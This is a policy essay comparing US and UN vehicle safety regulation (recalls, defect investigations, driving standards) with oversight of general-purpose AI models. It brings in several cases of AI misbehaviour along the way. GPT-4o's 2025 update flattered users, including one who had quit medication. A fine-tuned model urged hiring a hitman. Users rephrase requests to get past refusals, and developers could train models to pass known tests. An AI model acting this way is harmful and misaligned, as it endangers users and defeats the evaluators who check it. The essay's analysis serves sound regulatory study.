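On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. In one widely shared example, it praised a user who said they had stopped taking medication. OpenAI began to restore the previous version on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had done well on the company's usual tests. Some testers felt the model's manner was slightly off, but none of the checks that decided the release measured flattery.

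If an office with ODI's procedures had been responsible for ChatGPT, its data collection would have worked well, because users complained publicly within days. But ChatGPT users rarely know which version of the model produced an answer, so they couldn't have identified the product the way a car owner does by giving ODI a vehicle identification number. The office would have needed the time of the conversation and the developer's records to identify the version.

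Data review would have been harder. ODI can drop complaints about upholstery because upholstery does not cause crashes. A screener would have to read the conversations to judge complaints about flattery, because flattery that is harmless when somebody shares a poem is dangerous when somebody describes a plan to give up medication. Categorizing the complaints would also be a problem. The 2015 auditors found that manufacturers used ODI's 24 component codes inconsistently, and a language model has no components that correspond to kinds of bad advice.

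At the issue review, the update would score on one of the top two rows of ODI's chart, depending on how bad the injuries might be, because people who are being flattered are unlikely to notice a fault. The frequency is less clear. If there were a billion conversations a week and one in a million contained dangerous encouragement, the rate would be very low, but there would still be 1,000 dangerous conversations every week. The courts look at severity as well as the failure rate, and under the reasoning in the carburettor case 1,000 would surely be too many. An AI overseer that copied the chart should therefore score the total number of people at risk as well as the rate.

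Investigators would first ask whether the model had failed in normal operation. A truck wheel has a weight limit that the two sides can argue about, but a general-purpose model has no fixed intended use, so its developer can say that it was never meant to give medical advice. The wheel ruling largely defeats that defence, since any developer can foresee that people will ask about their health.

It does not define a failure. A broken wheel is a failure on any truck, but an AI system that agrees with a user is often responding correctly. The office would have to define failures separately for each use, starting with a few where the harm is clear, such as encouraging someone to stop prescribed treatment.

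The evidence would be better than in most vehicle cases because investigators could ask the old and new versions the same questions and count the dangerous answers from each. The government had no comparison this clear in the X-car case. OpenAI also gave a likely cause within a week, and under NHTSA's approach to software, a known cause can establish a defect without a long record of failures.

But the investigation would come far too late to protect anybody from this update. ODI took 57 days just to send Tesla its questions, whereas OpenAI withdrew the update after about four. The investigation would still be useful because it could reveal how the release process worked, including why OpenAI released the update despite its testers' doubts. Any remedy should cover that process, because the next harmful update will have a different fault.

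### Can a general-purpose model be recalled?

OpenAI's withdrawal of the update was in some ways an ideal recall. Nobody had to visit a dealer, and the company replaced the model for everyone in about a day. It could do this because the model ran on computers that it controlled. How well a recall works depends on how people get the model:

| How people use the model | Whom the developer can warn | Can the developer replace it? |
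|---|---|---|
| In the developer's own app | Account holders | Yes, within about a day |
| In another company's product | That company, but usually not its customers | Yes, though products built on the old version may stop working properly |
| From downloaded weights | Hardly anyone | No |

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who downloads them can keep, copy and alter them. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it has no list of owners to notify and no way to switch off the old copies. Some car owners also never respond to a recall, but carmakers can look up registrations and write to them again. An overseer has to check downloadable models before release, when ODI's methods are of little help. The AI Office's power to order a recall is therefore much more effective when a company runs its own model than when the weights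 are already in circulation.

Even a perfect replacement improves only future answers. Someone who stopped taking medication on the chatbot's advice needs to be told that the advice was bad. The 1966 Act's original duty to notify owners would help that person more than the later duty to repair. A developer could search its logs for dangerous conversations and contact the people involved, although many users would object to the search.

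The remaining difficulty is to show that the remedy worked. NHTSA had no agreed test for Tesla's Autopilot update, and Waymo's school bus fix apparently failed on the road. An AI overseer could set a test before it accepted a remedy. Suppose it wanted to be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 10,000 conversations of a certain type would produce dangerous encouragement. If the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent test conversations would be:

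(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

This falls to 5 percent when n is about 30,000, so the model would have to get through about that many conversations without a failure.

A developer can easily run that many test conversations, whereas Waymo cannot easily arrange 30,000 real encounters with school buses. But the result is informative only if the test conversations resemble real ones. A developer that knows the questions could also train the model to pass, so the overseer would have to keep them secret and write new ones for each recall.

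## Safety standards for automated driving

A recall deals with a product already in use, but an overseer that wants to keep a dangerous AI model from spreading as downloadable weights has to judge the model before release. At that stage, US vehicle regulation relies on safety standards, which a car must meet before anyone can sell it. In 2020, NHTSA asked the public how it might judge the safety of driving software, but it has not yet proposed a standard for how such software should drive.

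### Practicable, objective and needed for safety

The 1966 Act requires a safety standard to be practicable, to meet a need for motor vehicle safety, and to state its requirements in objective terms. The last condition is the hardest to meet when a standard covers software.

The leading case, *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), was about airbags. NHTSA had ordered car makers to install restraints that protect occupants automatically, and several manufacturers asked the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to overturn the order, arguing that airbags were not ready. The court answered that a standard can be practicable even if the technology still needs work, because Congress had wanted NHTSA to push the industry to improve its technology. It also accepted that the restraints would meet a safety need.

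The court sided with the manufacturers on the crash dummy. A car passed or failed based on the forces measured on a dummy, but NHTSA had described the dummy so loosely that the same car could pass with one and fail with another. The court held that an objective test gives identical results under identical conditions, and that the results must come from measuring instruments rather than anyone's opinion. NHTSA had to specify the dummy more precisely before it could enforce the requirement.

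This may sound pedantic, but a company that certifies its own cars has to be able to predict what a government laboratory will find.

### How NHTSA came to prefer recalls

NHTSA lost other cases too. In 1978 another appeals court threw out parts of a truck brake standard, after the antilock systems that truck makers had installed to comply proved unreliable on the road. Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), argue that such defeats changed the kind of agency NHTSA is.

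Until 1974, they write, NHTSA mainly issued standards, some of which required technology that companies did not want to develop. Judges were sceptical of these standards but supported recalls, as the D.C. Circuit did in the General Motors cases. Congress and the Reagan administration also pushed NHTSA away from standards and towards recalls. By the mid-1980s NHTSA had largely stopped issuing standards and was recalling vehicles aggressively.

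NHTSA returned to setting standards around 2000, mostly because Congress told it to, but the new standards were much less ambitious. One of Mashaw and Harfst's main examples is electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. Car makers were already adopting the technology when NHTSA required it, so they had little reason to sue. Mashaw and Harfst consider this kind of rule somewhat illusory, to the extent that the technology would have spread anyway.

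Mashaw and Harfst's evidence consists largely of case histories, and other scholars have challenged it. Cary Coglianese, a law professor, told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that empirical evidence did not support the supposed slowdown in rules and surge in recalls. Mashaw and Harfst reasonably reply that statistics covering the whole government are weak evidence about a particular agency. They also note that in some recent years NHTSA had recalled more vehicles than Americans bought new.

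They also claim that nobody has demonstrated that those recalls have any overall effect on road safety. If recalls do little, the defect work that NHTSA does best may save few lives. But a recall that prevented ten deaths would not be detectable in a national total of about 40,000, so the lack of a demonstrated effect is weak evidence that there is none.

Mashaw and Harfst observed that NHTSA issued policy statements on automated driving that it called non-binding but could back up with the threat of a recall. They suspected that courts might eventually object. NHTSA's 2016 bulletin on software defects fits this description. Tesla recalled the cars in the Autopilot case, so no court had to rule on the bulletin's reasoning.

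If Mashaw and Harfst are right, NHTSA's staff have had decades of practice investigating and negotiating, but much less practice specifying in advance how a new technology should perform. An overseer of general-purpose AI would have more trouble getting the second skill from NHTSA.

### Voluntary guidance and AV STEP

NHTSA's 2017 guidance, *A Vision for Safety*, listed twelve safety topics and encouraged companies to publish assessments of their own automated driving systems. NHTSA did not grade or approve the assessments. In December 2020, NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* asked for comments on a framework that would "objectively define, assess, and manage" how safely the software performs, but no proposed standard followed.

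The next attempt was the ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program, or AV STEP, which NHTSA proposed on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. Companies that chose to join would have reported more to NHTSA, disclosed more to the public, and had independent assessors examine their safety. In return, they could have received exemptions from standards that their vehicles did not meet.

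NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sets out the reasons. NHTSA had wanted AV STEP to give it oversight of a large share of automated driving, but industry comments suggested that participation would be "minimal". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the car makers' trade group, thought the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefits for most applicants. The National Safety Council, a non-profit safety organisation, wanted the programme to be mandatory. Commenters also disagreed about the states' role and raised concerns about the independent assessors, whom NHTSA had considered essential. NHTSA also said it was already removing barriers in other ways, such as speeding up exemptions.

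The prediction of low participation is believable because companies could already run driverless taxis without joining. But it also supports making the programme compulsory. Covington noted that the Trump administration had never advanced the proposal.

AV STEP would have given NHTSA's staff regular practice with outside assessments of driving software, which would have been valuable after the 2025 cuts to the automation team. The exemption that NHTSA granted in 2026 to Zoox, whose taxis have no steering wheel or pedals, is a partial substitute. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* says the company may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, under oversight that can change as the technology does. To grant such an exemption, NHTSA generally has to find that the vehicle would be at least as safe as one that met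 the standards. Staff will learn something from this process, but from only one company's cars.

### Removing the brake pedal

NHTSA has worked much more on standards that assume a human driver. In March 2026 it proposed letting vehicles without manual controls omit the gear display and exempting them from the standards for windscreen wipers and defrosters. In April it addressed the requirement to put a tyre placard on the "driver's side", which such vehicles don't have. In October it proposed removing more manual controls and adding special lights to identify automated vehicles, according to *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal* (Garner-Bunch, 2026).

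The brake proposal, which NHTSA issued on the day it withdrew AV STEP, is the most instructive. The existing standard requires a foot pedal. Under the proposal, a vehicle with no manual controls could instead have a component that turns an electronic command into braking force. NHTSA would measure stopping distance from when the software sends the command, instead of when a foot applies force, as it does now. The permitted distance would stay the same, and the parking brake would still have to hold the vehicle for five minutes on a 20 percent slope.

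These are sensible changes, since a passenger who can reach a brake pedal could interfere with the driving. But engineers checking compliance will measure how far a car travels after the signal to brake, as they have for decades. A car could pass even if its software never braked for pedestrians. NHTSA acknowledges this, calling whether the brakes come on at the right time "an independent question". The agency may learn something about how to warn passengers of a fault in a car with no driver, but it will learn almost nothing about judging the software's decisions.

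### Testing how software drives

A planned rule would require that skill. The Office of Management and Budget lists it in the government's regulatory agenda as *Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Performance Assessment* (RIN 2127-AM99). NHTSA intends to identify "behavioral competencies", meaning things a competent driver can do, and to devise "objective, practicable, and repeatable" tests for them. It also plans to find measures that predict safety outcomes for each competency. The agenda lists the rule as deregulatory, apparently because a uniform approach could replace differing state requirements.

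The rule is at the earliest formal stage, an advance notice, when NHTSA seeks comments before proposing anything. The notice was scheduled for October 2026 in the agenda, but NHTSA had apparently not published it by early December.

NHTSA has some experience to build on. In its test of electronic stability control, a machine turns the steering wheel in the same abrupt pattern on every run, and instruments record whether the car spins. The 2024 standard for automatic emergency braking goes further because the car itself must detect a vehicle or a pedestrian dummy ahead and brake in time, which tests how its software behaves. However, the standard covers a single task with one right answer. NHTSA has also since moved to give manufacturers two more years to comply, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

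Merging, which Avride's cars did badly, is harder to test. A car could meet a standard that set only a minimum gap by waiting forever at the end of a slip road. NHTSA would also have to define when caution becomes obstruction, decide which speeds and traffic patterns to include, and check that cars that pass the test crash less. Evaluators of language models do the same kind of work when they try to find test questions that predict how a model will behave in use.

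The *Chrysler* ruling adds a further difficulty. Suppose a standard has 20 driving scenarios, and a car's software handles each one correctly 99 percent of the time. Small differences in light or timing account for the failures. The chance that the car passes all 20 in one attempt is:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

If the manufacturer and a government laboratory each run the whole test once, the chance that they reach opposite verdicts is:

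2 × 0.82 × 0.18 ≈ 0.30

So they would disagree about the same car almost a third of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that a test give identical results. NHTSA could run each scenario 100 times and allow up to 40 failures in the 2,000 runs. This car would average 20 failures and almost never exceed the limit. But the agency would then have to defend a standard that explicitly allows some failures, and 2,000 track runs would take so long that it would probably have to use simulation.

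The test also has to be public. In Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison told Bloomberg that a manufacturer should "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. But a public test encourages companies to tune their software to it. A standard can limit this problem by setting ranges of speeds and distances from which the government picks without warning. A body overseeing AI without an objectivity requirement could keep its test questions secret.

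Much of the preparatory work is happening outside NHTSA. The agency is funding a three-year, $5 million consortium with an affiliate of SAE International to gather data for the first performance standards. NIST, the federal standards institute that houses CAISSI, is building a simulator and a set of driving scenarios. It presents the work as a contribution to the country's capacity to evaluate AI, and will let regulators and industry decide what performance is acceptable. If the NIST team shares its methods with CAISSI, the work could become a clearer case of transfer than anything NHTSA has done.

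In *Enabling American Innovation Through a National Safety Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, Owens (2025) proposes that regulators develop traffic scenarios covering most of what an automated car should handle, and let developers pool data on the unusual scenes those scenarios would miss. Owens, a former acting administrator of NHTSA, now works for Nuro, which develops automated driving and would benefit from clear rules. The plan is still reasonable, because a shared library of rare events would give a small agency more cases than its own staff could collect.

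Morrison wants to finish the requirements before Trump's term ends in January 2029. The consortium, which began in the summer of 2026, would still have some months left then. NHTSA would be issuing a final standard unusually quickly if it met that schedule.

### The UN regulation

While NHTSA was looking for tests, other governments settled on a different approach. On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules, approved a global technical regulation on automated driving. The United States, China, the EU, Japan, Canada and the UK supported it.

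Manufacturers have four main duties under the regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

- **Safety management.** The company must have a system for managing safety. UN News (2026) adds that the system must cover the software's whole life, from development onwards, and undergo audits.
- **Safety case.** The company's case must show that the software can safely do the entire task of driving.
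- **Tests.** The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. The company also has to show that its test environments are credible. A simulator that makes wet roads too grippy, for instance, would make braking look safer than it is.
- **Monitoring in use.** After launch, the company must keep checking how the vehicles perform and report on it.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft guidance and interpretation document* (2026) describes performance requirements for ordinary driving, critical situations and system failures. But the regulation sets no single numerical threshold that a car must beat, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

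Governments are still revising the approach. GlobalAutoRegs lists an October proposal that manufacturers prepare an emergency plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Such a plan would make sense for language models too, since one bad update can reach every user at once.

The American vote did not make the regulation law in the United States. When NHTSA (2026) asked for comments on the draft, it explained that a country in this treaty system is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of the text, but can decline by giving written notice. To adopt any of it, NHTSA would have to write a safety standard that meets the three conditions in the 1966 Act. A rule that a company must have a convincing safety case would probably fail the objectivity condition, because someone would have to judge whether the case is convincing. The car makers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive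 Innovation (2026), had the same concern and urged NHTSA to press for requirements that companies could verify for themselves.

NHTSA might adopt only the parts it can turn into measurements, or make a safety case a condition of an exemption. Otherwise Congress would have to change the Act. Legislators who use the 1966 Act as a template for AI should therefore be careful with the objectivity clause. It protects companies from arbitrary verdicts, but copying it into an AI law could rule out the kind of assessment that best suits a general-purpose model.

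A parallel UN regulation covers countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale, and it sets competence requirements for those authorities. Switzerland asked whether the requirements also applied to a country that merely accepts another's approvals, and the British delegate said they applied only to the authority granting the approval. So the expertise may end up in a few approval authorities, while other countries rely on their judgement. Neither those countries nor the United States will gain much practice at reading safety cases this way.

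### Instruments with and without driving scenarios

An instrument that consists of driving scenarios is of little direct use to someone who oversees language models. The others might be more useful.

| Instrument | What somebody has to judge | Does it need driving scenarios? |
|---|---|---|
| Brake proposal | Stopping distance after an electronic command | No |
| Planned behavioural standard | How the car handles merges, junctions and other tasks | Yes |
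| UN tests | Performance in simulation, on tracks and on roads | Yes |
| UN safety management audit | Whether the company finds hazards and acts on them | No |
| UN safety case | Whether the argument holds and the evidence supports it | For the evidence, not for the logic |
| UN monitoring in use | Whether the company notices and reports failures | Only to define some of the failures |

The brake proposal does not cover the software's decisions, so it needs no scenarios, but it also does not help with overseeing general-purpose AI. The audits, safety cases and monitoring do cover those decisions, and they resemble documents that AI developers already produce.

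California's law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, which safeguards they use and how they decide whether to release a model. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, and the state can fine them if they don't follow their own framework. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice commit to giving the AI Office a similar framework and, for each covered model, a report, close to a safety case, that explains why the model's systemic risks are acceptable.

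The UN regulation presupposes an auditor, but California's law doesn't require an independent audit of a developer's framework, only a description of how the developer uses outside evaluators. An assessor trained on cars could be well qualified to audit such a framework but have no official role under the California law.

### Could a vehicle assessor judge an AI developer?

Suppose an auditor who has spent five years auditing driverless taxi companies visits OpenAI after it released an overly flattering model update in April 2025 despite some testers' doubts. The auditor would ask who could have delayed the release on the testers' word alone, where the company had recorded their concerns, and whether an earlier problem of the same kind had led to any change. The auditor could ask all of this without knowing how a language model works, and could have asked Cruise similar questions about its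 incomplete crash reports.

An organization can do well in audits of this kind by having good paperwork. An auditor who had read only ODI's written procedures would have been impressed. In a useful audit, the auditor selects actual decisions and traces what people did. This method applies well to AI developers, perhaps better than any other practice in vehicle regulation.

The safety case is a more demanding test. In a safety case, a taxi company might argue that its cars are safe enough for daytime service in Dallas because it has identified the hazards, tests show that each one rarely leads to a crash, and monitoring will reveal anything it missed. An AI developer might argue that releasing a model will not help anyone make a biological weapon, because the model lacks the necessary knowledge or because safeguards would stop users from obtaining it.

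An assessor trained on the taxi could find many weak points in the developer's argument. If the developer tested its safeguards with 500 obvious requests, the assessor would ask whether a determined attacker would phrase requests so plainly, just as they would ask a taxi company whether its simulator includes heavy rain. The assessor would also see that the two halves of the argument are alternatives, so if the safeguards fail, the argument depends entirely on the claim that the model lacks the knowledge.

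But the taxi assessor couldn't tell whether the model's answers about growing a pathogen were useful to somebody in a laboratory, so biologists would have to judge that. The assessor is also used to having a benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers, and a record of past crashes that shows which hazards matter. There is no comparable rate for biological attacks carried out with AI help, and collecting the data would mean waiting for attacks to happen.

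Reviewers have already assessed such arguments for AI models without needing people from vehicle regulation. In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage the work of people using it. The evaluation organisation METR reviewed the report and agreed that the risk was very low, but disagreed with parts of the reasoning. Its criticisms depended on its staff's years of testing language models as well as on logic, so a vehicle assessor would probably have been more useful as a member of the team than as its head.

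Vehicle specialists might have more to learn than to teach about how an AI system's safety depends on its data and changes over its life. In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) surveyed research, technical standards and regulation in the field. They found that standards for AI safety in cars lagged behind general AI standards in accounting for a system's dependence on data and in covering its whole life. They also warned that fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model for a particular task, changes the model and makes earlier proofs of its safety obsolete. AI developers routinely fine-tune their models, so an assessor used to approving finished cars could easily accept evidence that applies only to an earlier version.

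A few months of training might therefore be enough for a good vehicle auditor to examine a developer's management, but judging the developer's whole safety case would take a team with other specialists. NHTSA could supply few such auditors because it withdrew the programme that might have trained them. An AI office could also recruit today from the offshore oil and gas industry, where Britain has required safety cases for platforms since the early 1990s, after the explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people.

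## How far general-purpose AI differs from automated driving

A vehicle auditor could question an AI developer's managers but would need a biologist to check the developer's claims about pathogens. Some scholars think this problem is general, and that experience with task-specific AI is poor preparation for overseeing general-purpose models. Wang and colleagues argue this most fully, but their main examples are systems that screen job applicants, score borrowers and vet tenants, and they hardly mention cars. They identify four differences between task-specific and general-purpose AI. Some of these are larger for cars than for credit scoring, while others are much smaller.

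### Four differences, tried on cars

They first argue that a general-purpose model is a poor target for regulation. A hiring tool and a credit-scoring tool both help someone make decisions about people, so both raise questions of discrimination, explanation and privacy, and one law can cover them. A language model can also write children's stories and debug programs, and those uses have few risks in common. A regulator who regulates the model itself can only use technical properties, such as the computing power used to train it. But a computing threshold can miss a small model that spreads misinformation and cover a large one that simulates the climate.

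Cars are an even better target than hiring tools. Everyone agrees that a car should get people somewhere without hitting anything, and NHTSA has never needed to regulate driving software by its size. This difference from general-purpose AI affects who would need NHTSA's skills. Wang and colleagues want governments to regulate uses of AI and to write rules for models only as a last resort, when rules on use are impractical, the harm is severe and plausible, and the benefits exceed the costs. Biological weapons are one of their main examples. If governments took this advice, existing regulators would handle most uses, and an overseer of models would be left mainly with catastrophic risks, where an agency that investigates collisions has the least to teach. This is probably the strongest argument against transfer, although Wang and colleagues don't make it.

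They also argue that nobody can evaluate a general-purpose model as reliably as a task-specific one. To test a credit-scoring system, developers can hold back some past loan records, have the system predict which borrowers repaid, and count the errors. The test has an obvious target, it covers the kind of input the system will receive, and another evaluator can repeat it. For a language model, evaluators write questions that are supposed to measure general abilities such as reasoning, but the questions often don't resemble the tasks people use the model for. The results also change with the wording of the prompt and any later fine-tuning.

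Driving is somewhere in between. Some driving tests are about as clear as the loan test. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former NHTSA adviser, recently tested whether cars in automatic driving mode could detect a pedestrian. The cars drove towards an inflatable dummy at 40 miles an hour, a couple of hundred times. She said in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) that one system now on the market could not reliably detect the dummy.

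Overall safety is much harder to measure, even for a single task, because deaths are so rare. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* (2024) cites a RAND finding that a company would need hundreds of millions of miles to show that its cars were as safe as human drivers. The arithmetic is simple. At the national rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a company whose cars killed nobody could be 95 percent confident of beating that rate after:

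3 ÷ (1.2 ÷ 100 million) = 250 million miles

The safety researcher Philip Koopman estimates that unimpaired drivers travel about 200 million miles per death. To show that its automated cars are safer, a company would need about 600 million miles without a death. Even when a defined task like driving makes it clear what to measure, collecting enough data can take years.

The third difference is that general-purpose models raise legal questions that seldom came up before, including copyright in what they produce, libel, fraud with cloned voices, and help with chemical or biological weapons. Each has its own law and experts, and NHTSA's staff have no special knowledge of any of them. Copyright and libel matter less here, because courts settle most of those disputes whether or not a government has an AI overseer. But Wang and colleagues are plainly right that an overseer needs other experts to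 deal with weapons.

Finally, responsibility for harm is harder to assign with general-purpose AI. A bank and its software supplier often develop a credit-scoring system together, and both know what it is for. The developer of a language model cannot foresee many of its uses, and courts are reluctant to hold anyone liable for harm they couldn't foresee. American product law lets a court consider whether a component was defective or whether another company caused the problem when installing it. But once a second company has fine-tuned a model, nobody can cleanly separate the original model from the changes.

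Car makers have always bought parts from suppliers, and they can now buy or download driving software that is just as hard to separate. NVIDIA has released Alpamayo 2 Super, a 34-billion-parameter driving model, under a licence that lets car makers and suppliers fine-tune it and sell the result. People had already downloaded models from the Alpamayo family more than 500,000 times. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a proposal by the researchers Sever and Contissa to clarify liability among manufacturers, software providers and operators.

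US vehicle law partly addresses this problem by requiring the company that makes the finished car to certify it and recall it if it is defective. If a fine-tuned Alpamayo model drove badly, NHTSA could require the car maker to fix it without first deciding whether NVIDIA was to blame. Wang and colleagues accept that a long chain of companies is manageable as long as somebody is liable in the end. Much of this difference therefore comes from the law rather than the technology, and a legislature could reduce it by making one company answerable for each AI product, although that would not help when a person downloads a model and runs it at home.

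### Other differences that cars bring out

Crashes are easier to recognise and count than most of the harm that language models do, so a body overseeing AI would have less data in which to look for patterns.

Companies can also choose where their automated cars drive. Driverless taxi companies restrict their cars to areas where they have tested them extensively, and they can add a new city or type of road when they are ready. Chatbot users, by contrast, can type anything. A developer can train a chatbot to refuse certain topics, but users can often get around this by rephrasing the question.

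Deliberate misuse is rarely the main hazard on the road. Most drivers who misuse driver assistance are inattentive, and they have good reason to want the car to be safe because they are in it. A fraudster who clones somebody's voice, by contrast, intends the harm and will look for another method when a safeguard works. Vehicle regulators have met a few adversaries, such as the researchers who hacked the Jeep in 2015, and Brookings mentions deliberately engineered conditions that made a vision system read a stop sign as a 45 mile-an-hour limit. But NHTSA has had little practice with opponents who adapt. ODI's risk chart uses the frequency of past failures to judge a danger, which is little help in predicting what an opponent will try next.

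Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, adds that outsiders can examine cars more freely than advanced AI models. Governments and academics can buy a car, take it apart and crash it. AI companies protect their most advanced models as trade secrets, and an outsider who tests one over the internet cannot tell how often real users ask similar questions, what filters affect the answers, or whether the company has changed the model since the test.

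This argument is convincing for brakes and airbags but much less so for driving software. NHTSA can buy a Tesla, but Waymo does not sell its driverless taxis. Engineers cannot tell how a trained driving model will behave by reading its parameters, just as they cannot with a language model, and the company can replace the model with an update. In this respect, vehicle regulators have the same problem as overseers of general-purpose AI, and they have had it for longer.

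### Large models inside the car

In early driving systems, one program might detect pedestrians, another track cars and another recognize green lights. Waymo has replaced many such programs with a few large models. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), its models benefit from the same scaling laws as language models, meaning that their performance improves predictably with more data and computing power.

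Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains how the company's driving system works. One part of the main model combines readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) so that the car can react quickly. Another part, a vision-language model that handles both images and text, interprets rare scenes. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, this part can prompt the car to take another route even when there is room to pass. The full model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo installs smaller models trained to imitate it. A separate system checks every path that the driving model proposes.

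Other companies rely on large models even more. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing single networks that turn sensor readings directly into steering commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios that such systems do not meet his company's safety bar and that even the best AI models hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so, because the safety standards it recommends favour a company with its long head start. But the companies disagree only about how many checks to put around a large model, and none of them proposes going back to a collection of small programs.

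The use of language models in automated driving has brought with it the problems of testing them. Alpamayo combines a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with a much smaller part that turns its conclusions into a path for the car. NVIDIA reports that on a benchmark of reasoning about driving, Alpamayo scored 0.433 and OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 0.502. The higher score does not show that GPT-5.5 is the better driver, because Waymo finds that vision-language models respond too slowly to control a car and, without help from other systems, are not good enough at judging where things are. The benchmark measures an ability that is only loosely related to driving, and Wang and her co-authors make the same complaint about tests of general-purpose models.

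A regulator would also need to read the detailed results. NVIDIA wrote in its announcement that Alpamayo ranked first on all the driving benchmarks it had evaluated, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the GPT-5.5 score.

New Lines Institute (2026) calls the old distinction between narrow and general models quaint, and this is increasingly true of the technology inside cars. Overseers of both kinds of product now have to deal with opaque models, updates that change behaviour, and test scores that can mislead. But an automated car still only has to drive, and Waymo can check a planned path against the laws of physics and the traffic code and reject it if it would cause a collision. A developer can also filter a chatbot's answers, but somebody must first decide which answers are wrong, and people disagree on many questions.

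Shared technology helps NHTSA's expertise carry over to general-purpose AI only if its staff learn how the technology works. In recalls they often don't have to, because ODI is not required to find the cause of a software defect. An investigator could therefore handle many failures of large models and learn very little about the models.

### Cummings's five lessons

Cummings agreed in late 2021 to become NHTSA's senior safety adviser. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she argues that driving software and language models work on the same principles because both make statistical guesses, one about the next steering input and the other about the next word. She draws five lessons from her time at the agency, and in *Deploying AI* she presents them as lessons for "any kind of algorithmic decision maker".

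Others think the comparison goes too far. Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations* stresses the fundamental differences between manipulating words and driving on public roads, where lives are at stake. Cummings similarly conceded that a language model may give you nonsense but a self-driving car can kill you. That contrast has weakened. Hadfield mentions wrongful death lawsuits that blame chatbot companies for young people's suicides.

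Cummings's examples end in 2023, so her lessons need checking against what has happened since.

**Human errors in driving give way to human errors in coding.** OpenAI's 2025 update, which made its model overly flattering, fits this lesson well, although "coding" is too narrow a word. The company's staff made the mistake before release, in how they trained the model rather than in a line of code. Waymo's record on injury crashes suggests that automation can still greatly reduce the number of errors.

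**Failures are hard to predict.** Cummings's main example is phantom braking, when a car suddenly brakes hard for no obvious reason. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it from Tesla owners. Language models have failed in stranger ways. Hadfield describes a model that, after being fine-tuned on examples of insecure computer code, advised users who were unhappy with their spouses to hire a hitman. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote AI as Normal Technology, observe that the spread of AI companions and some harmful effects of flattery surprised most observers. This lesson has held up best, but it also limits what an AI overseer can learn from cars. If failures are this hard to predict, no one can use a list of the ways cars have failed to predict how the next language model will fail.

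Cummings's conclusion that the models behind automated driving, and language models too, cannot cope with missing information now looks too strong. It was drawn from a June 2022 crash in which a Cruise taxi began a left turn, wrongly predicted that an oncoming car was about to turn, and stopped in the middle of the junction, where the other car hit it. But Waymo uses its vision-language model for situations far outside the car's standard training, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand at the scene of a collision.

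The remaining problem is reliability. According to Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors propose measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. Suppose two agents each complete 90 percent of their tasks correctly. One always fails at the same kinds of task, while the other has a one-in-ten chance of failing at any task. They are equally accurate, but users can learn to work around only the first agent's failures.

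**Maintaining AI matters as much as creating it.** In March 2023 a Cruise taxi ran into the back of an articulated bus because its model used the dimensions of a normal bus. Cummings argues that developers must keep their models up to date because the world changes. Waymo has largely automated this work. One of its models flags poor driving, and the company uses those events to retrain the driving model, then tests the result in simulation before releasing it. More recent events show that maintenance can also cause failures or leave them in place. OpenAI's flattering model was an update, and Waymo's fix for cars passing school buses apparently did not work. An overseer therefore has to check updates as carefully as new products.

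**AI can fail across a whole system at once.** A driverless car that stops in a situation it can't handle may be safe, but many cars stopping at once can block a city. Cummings told Physics Today that this happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo's cars stopped during a power cut and waited for remote operators. ODI would have trouble describing this as a defect in any one car. Thousands of companies using the same language model could face a similar failure if it went offline or began making the same mistake for all of them.

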